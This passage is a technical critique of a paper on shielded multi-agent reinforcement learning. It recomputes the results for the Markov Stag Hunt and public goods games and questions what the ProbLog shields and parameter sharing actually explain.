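The outcome would still fail the removal test, because without the shield and its penalty, either agent could earn about 0.2 more per round by defecting whenever the multiplier was below 2 while its partner kept cooperating. The shield would make both agents better off by keeping them away from the game's equilibrium.

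## Rule strength, group size and partial shielding

In the two-player games, a shield could determine the outcome by forbidding one of two actions. In the Markov Stag Hunt, cooperation takes more than one decision because agents have to find a stag on a grid, wait for each other and attack at the same moment. A rule can cover just the final attack or the whole hunt. Chatterji and Acar used the game to compare a weak rule with a strong one, to train larger groups, and to test whether shielding some agents changes the behaviour of the others.

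### The hunt on a grid

The game comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer, whose code is not public. Chatterji and Acar approximated the game from its published description and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

Two agents share a 5 by 5 grid with one stag and two plants. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. An agent that reaches a plant harvests it and earns a reward of 2. If both agents are on the stag's cell at the same step, each earns 10, but an agent that attacks the stag alone loses 2. A harvested plant or attacked stag reappears elsewhere on the grid, and the stag does not move otherwise. Each agent sees the contents of all 25 cells, although the paper says the game has imperfect information.

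Each shield also receives the stag's direction, whether the stag is next to the shield's own agent, and whether the stag is next to the other agent.

| Situation | Moves allowed by the strong shield | Moves allowed by the weak shield |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not next to the stag | Only moves towards the stag | Any |
| The agent is next to the stag, but the other agent is not | Only staying | Any |
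| Both agents are next to the stag | Only moves towards the stag | Only moves towards the stag |

All these facts are either true or false, so each move has a safety of 0 or 1. Both shields therefore act as action masks, even though they are written in ProbLog.

### Results for two agents

The table gives averages per episode for PPO agents.

| Agents | Stags | Solo attacks | Plants | Reward in training | Reward in evaluation |
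|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.09 | 5.50 | 18.74 | 13.71 | 16.07 |
| Weak shield | 12.80 | 14.25 | 18.73 | 68.48 | 79.80 |
| Strong shield | 77.32 | 11.07 | 11.33 | 386.86 | 393.07 |

The counts add up both agents' results, while the reward is the average for one agent. With the strong shield, for example:

(10 × 77.32 + 2 × 11.33 − 2 × 11.07) / 2 = 386.86

The 77.32 stags therefore correspond to about 39 joint hunts per episode, and the 12.80 stags under the weak shield correspond to about six. Unshielded agents completed one joint hunt in roughly 22 episodes.

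Chatterji and Acar conclude that stronger shields improve both safety and coordination, but their safety scores do not support the claim about safety. The weak shield scores 0.96 and the strong one 0.95, each measured against that shield's own rules. An agent satisfies the weak rules automatically unless both agents are next to the stag, so the two scores measure different things. If the software follows the printed rules, the shielded policy should score exactly 1, so the reported values may describe the base policy instead.

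### How much of the hunt the strong rules script

The strong shield allows at most two of the five moves, and it allows two only when the stag is in a different row and a different column from the agent. Both moves then bring the agent equally close to the stag, so the agent can choose its route but not whether to hunt.

An untrained policy that picks at random among the allowed moves should therefore do well. After a joint hunt, both agents are on the same cell. If the new stag is d steps away, every allowed move brings them one step closer, so both reach it after exactly d steps. Two different cells on this grid are 3⅓ steps apart on average, which allows roughly 60 joint hunts in 200 steps, worth about 600 to each agent, with almost no solo attacks.

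This calculation assumes that "next to the stag" means only the four cells that share a side with it. If it also includes the four diagonal cells, the rules can cause solo attacks. Suppose one agent is directly to the left of the stag and the other is diagonally above and to the right of it. Both must move towards the stag, but only the first can reach it in one step, so it attacks alone and loses 2. With diagonals included, an untrained pair would make about 41 joint hunts and 18 solo attacks per episode. Each agent would earn about 390 before counting any plants, compared with the 386.86 that the trained agents earned in total.

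On either reading, the printed rules alone are enough to explain the reported reward. The calculation assumes that the stag reappears at random and that the software follows the printed rules. Chatterji and Acar could have tested this directly by running the strong shield with an untrained policy, but they report no such test. Their training curves begin with untrained networks, so the first few episodes would be close to such a test, but they do not discuss those episodes.

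They also report no comparison with reward shaping, in which the designer adds small rewards for useful steps. An agent could earn a bonus for getting closer to the stag or for waiting beside it until its partner arrives. This would give the learner much of the knowledge contained in the strong shield without blocking any moves. Without this comparison, we cannot tell whether the agents benefited from shielding itself or just from detailed instructions.

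### A baseline that barely learned the game

Chatterji and Acar describe the unshielded agents as avoiding the risk of cooperation and consistently harvesting plants for a small, reliable reward. The harvest counts suggest that they had learned very little. Together they harvested 18.74 plants in 200 steps, or one per agent every 21 steps. If each agent had always walked straight to a plant of its own, it would have harvested about 60 plants and earned a reward of about 120.

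An agent that moves at random needs about 70 steps on average to reach a particular object on this grid. Two such agents would harvest about 12 plants per episode and attack the stag alone about six times. The trained agents harvested more plants, but their 5.50 solo attacks were close to the number expected by chance, so there is little sign that they had learned to avoid the stag.

In the original Stag Hunt, unshielded agents reliably settled on joint Hare, which is an equilibrium. The corresponding outcome on the grid is efficient plant harvesting, which the unshielded agents had not reached. The weak shield's reward of 68.48 is five times theirs but only a little over half of what efficient harvesting would bring, so the weak shield would look much less effective against a better-trained baseline. The strong shield would still be well ahead, because joint hunting brings far more reward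 than harvesting.

The weak shield also increased solo attacks from 5.50 to 14.25. Chatterji and Acar interpret this as greater willingness to take risks, but if diagonal cells count as next to the stag, the shield forces some of these attacks.

### Groups of two to five

The next experiment varied the group size from two to five agents. It compared independent PPO, PPO with a shared critic, and PPO with a shared actor and critic, each without shields and with the strong shield on every agent.

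Larger shielded groups hunted more stags. Groups whose agents shared both networks hunted the most stags, made the most solo attacks and earned the highest rewards. The reward per agent tended to fall as groups grew, which Chatterji and Acar expected because the grid, the number of stags and plants, and the episode length stayed the same.

The stag totals exaggerate the improvement if they add up all agents' successes, as the totals for pairs do. One stag would then add 3 to the total if three agents hunted it together, but only 2 if two did. Under the rules, agents should also attack as soon as two of them are next to the stag, so in a group of five the others often arrive too late. If two agents share each stag, a group of five has to hunt 2.5 times as many stags as a pair to get the same average reward.

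Without shields, agents that shared both networks did worst, with very little reward and a safety score near zero. Chatterji and Acar conclude that parameter sharing alone does not produce prosocial behaviour. But even a policy that picks each of the five moves with equal probability would score between 0.2 and 0.4 in every situation, because the strong rules always allow one or two moves. The agents must have chosen forbidden moves almost all the time, and they also earned little from plants. This looks more like failed training, perhaps with all the agents repeating the same useless move, than a choice of plants over stags.

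### Always contributing in a public goods game

Chatterji and Acar call it partial shielding when only some members of a group have shields. They first tested it in a five-player public goods game, with anywhere from zero to five players shielded. The shield always made a player invest their coins. The mean multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 7.5.

More cooperation in such a group can come from:

- the shielded agents' own actions, because two of five agents that always cooperate guarantee a cooperation rate of 40% even if nobody else changes
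- the unshielded agents' best responses, if cooperation becomes more rewarding for them when others cooperate
- shared weights, if training on the shielded agents' experience also changes the unshielded agents' networks

Best responses cannot explain much in this game. An agent that invests 2 coins gets back 2f/5, where f is the multiplier, because the proceeds are split among five players, so it loses money whenever f is below 5, however many others invest. The next table uses f = 2.5, so each investment costs the investor 2 coins and gives every player, including the investor, 1 coin. The unshielded players act in their own interest and keep their coins.

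| Shielded players | Reward for each shielded player | Reward for each unshielded player | Average reward | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | – | 5.0 | 100% |

Cooperation and average reward rise with every added shield, but unshielded players don't change their behaviour, because each would always lose 1 by investing. Shielded players earn less than unshielded ones, and a single shielded player earns less than it would if nobody cooperated. A shield that always requires cooperation also prevents a player from retaliating against those who keep their coins.

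Chatterji and Acar report the same pattern in their experiments. Groups with more shielded agents cooperated more, and they also earned more reward when the mean multiplier was between 1 and 5. As the table shows, this result alone is not evidence that the shielded agents influenced the unshielded ones. When the mean was 7.5, all groups learned to cooperate. Self-interest would predict this, because almost every round then has a multiplier above 5.

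To measure influence, the researchers would need to report the unshielded agents' cooperation separately. It can also be calculated from the overall rate C when k of n agents are shielded:

unshielded cooperation = (C − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

With two of five agents shielded, an overall cooperation rate of 40% means the unshielded agents never cooperate, and a rate of 55% means they cooperate 25% of the time. The text gives neither overall rates nor separate rates for the unshielded agents.

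### What shared weights add

The comparison between learning methods is better evidence of influence. Agents that shared both the actor and the critic cooperated at least as much as the other groups with the same number of shields, and sometimes more. Shielded agents always cooperated in every group, so any difference must come from the unshielded agents. Some of that difference could still be due to how the methods behave without shields, so the fairest measure would be the increase from each method's unshielded baseline.

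Under the published formulas, a shared actor could not learn to cooperate from the shielded agents' updates, because a shield that allows only one action gives the actor no gradient. This finding therefore suggests that the software may calculate the safety penalty from the base policy instead.

Shared weights can also spread behaviour that benefits nobody. At a mean multiplier of 0.5, a group gets back on average only half of what it invests, yet agents with a shared actor and critic cooperated the most. Chatterji and Acar describe this as prosocial behaviour that reduces the agents' individual rewards, but it also reduces the group's reward. With a multiplier of exactly 0.5, each additional investor lowers the average reward by 0.2, from 2 when nobody invests to 1 when everybody does. The unshielded agents were copying the shielded ones rather than learning when cooperation was useful.

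Sharing weights can reduce the number of shields a team needs during training, but it also requires one designer to train all the agents together. The designer can't use it to influence agents that someone else trains.

### A committed partner in the hunt

In the two-player Stag Hunt matrix game, Stag is the best reply to a partner that always plays Stag, so even an agent without a shield has a reason to cooperate with such a partner. In the public goods game, by contrast, a player loses the same amount by contributing, whatever the others do.

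The same applies on the grid. Suppose two agents are on different sides of the stag, and the unshielded one attacks. If its partner is also untrained and picks each of the five moves with equal probability, the partner joins in 20% of the time, so the attack earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 on average, less than a plant. If the partner has the strong shield, it always attacks at the same step, and the unshielded agent earns 10.

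The shielded agent takes on the risk while its partner is learning, because it has to attack whenever both are next to the stag, even if the partner does something else. With a partner that still moves at random, its average reward is only 0.4 per attack. The partner loses nothing by failing to join in, but it misses a reward of 10.

Chatterji and Acar also trained pairs in which only one agent had the strong shield, with and without parameter sharing. This setup is well suited to measuring influence because a joint hunt requires the unshielded agent to take part. Without shared weights, an increase in joint hunts would suggest that the unshielded agent was responding to its partner, although the agent could also be meeting a waiting partner by chance. The current version of the paper presents these results only as training curves. The curves average three runs according to the captions,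 but the main text lists five runs for all results.

The main experiment used groups of five agents and gave the strong shield to between zero and five of them. The total number of stags hunted rose with each added shield under all three learning methods. Groups that shared both networks improved the most, and they were already well ahead of the other groups when two agents were shielded.

The jump from one shielded agent to two could happen without any influence on the unshielded agents, because two shielded agents can hunt without the rest of the group. As in the public goods game, the text does not report the unshielded agents' results separately. The advantage of shared networks again suggests that behaviour spread through the weights. This evidence is weaker than in the public goods game, since shielded agents on the grid can still choose between routes, and the learning method may affect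 how well they choose.

Groups that shared both networks also harvested more plants as more agents received shields, while the other groups harvested slightly fewer. Chatterji and Acar suggest that the agents may have become more alike and better at exploiting easy rewards, or that they divided the work, with some hunting while others gathered plants. A division of labour is hard to reconcile with the strong rules when all five agents are shielded, because none of them is allowed to turn away from the stag to reach a plant. A simpler explanation may be that the stag reappears elsewhere after each successful hunt, so agents that hunt more often cross the grid more often and pass over more plants.

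### Where the rules come from

The strong shield works because its designer already knew how to hunt a stag. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that designers will not always know how to write such a shield and may want to leave more for the agents to learn. They give this as a reason for the weak shield, which specifies only the final attack. Under the weak shield, the agents had to learn to find the stag and wait for each other, and they completed about a sixth as many joint hunts as with the strong shield.

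Learning can replace some of this manual work. Ascari and colleagues point out that a neural network can supply the probabilities of the facts in a ProbLog shield. In the hunt, it could estimate from a camera image whether another agent is next to the stag. The designer would still have to write the rule that makes this fact count in favour of attacking. Rules that look several steps ahead can be cumbersome to write exactly. Ascari and colleagues avoid some of this work by shielding whole sequences of actions, which could in principle include "walk to the stag". However, their method is for a single agent.

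*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns transition probabilities, and Melcer and colleagues learn shields without being given a specification. Both approaches suit problems where experience shows what to avoid. Coordination is harder because the same move can be harmful or useful depending on the partner. Untrained agents that attack the stag usually do so alone and lose 2. A shield that treated this loss as a violation could learn to keep agents away from the stag, so the group would harvest plants instead.

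A designer could also write one rule for the group and let an algorithm derive a shield for each agent, as Yang and Yoshida do. This makes the individual shields easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what the group should do.

Wang and colleagues (2024), whom Chatterji and Acar cite, use constraints written in natural language. These would be easier for non-specialists to write, but ordinary instructions leave out details that matter in this game. "Hunt the stag together" does not specify whether a diagonal cell counts as next to the stag, and in the calculation above an untrained pair makes either 60 or 41 joint hunts depending on that detail.

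Chatterji and Acar list as a limitation that their method relies on rules written in advance. Such rules are easy to write for simple games but become complicated in changing, real-world systems, and they may contain biases, vague definitions or security weaknesses. They also mention how much computation ProbLog needs. For partly shielded groups, they suggest weighting the updates to shared parameters, so training can adjust the balance between following the rule and earning reward.
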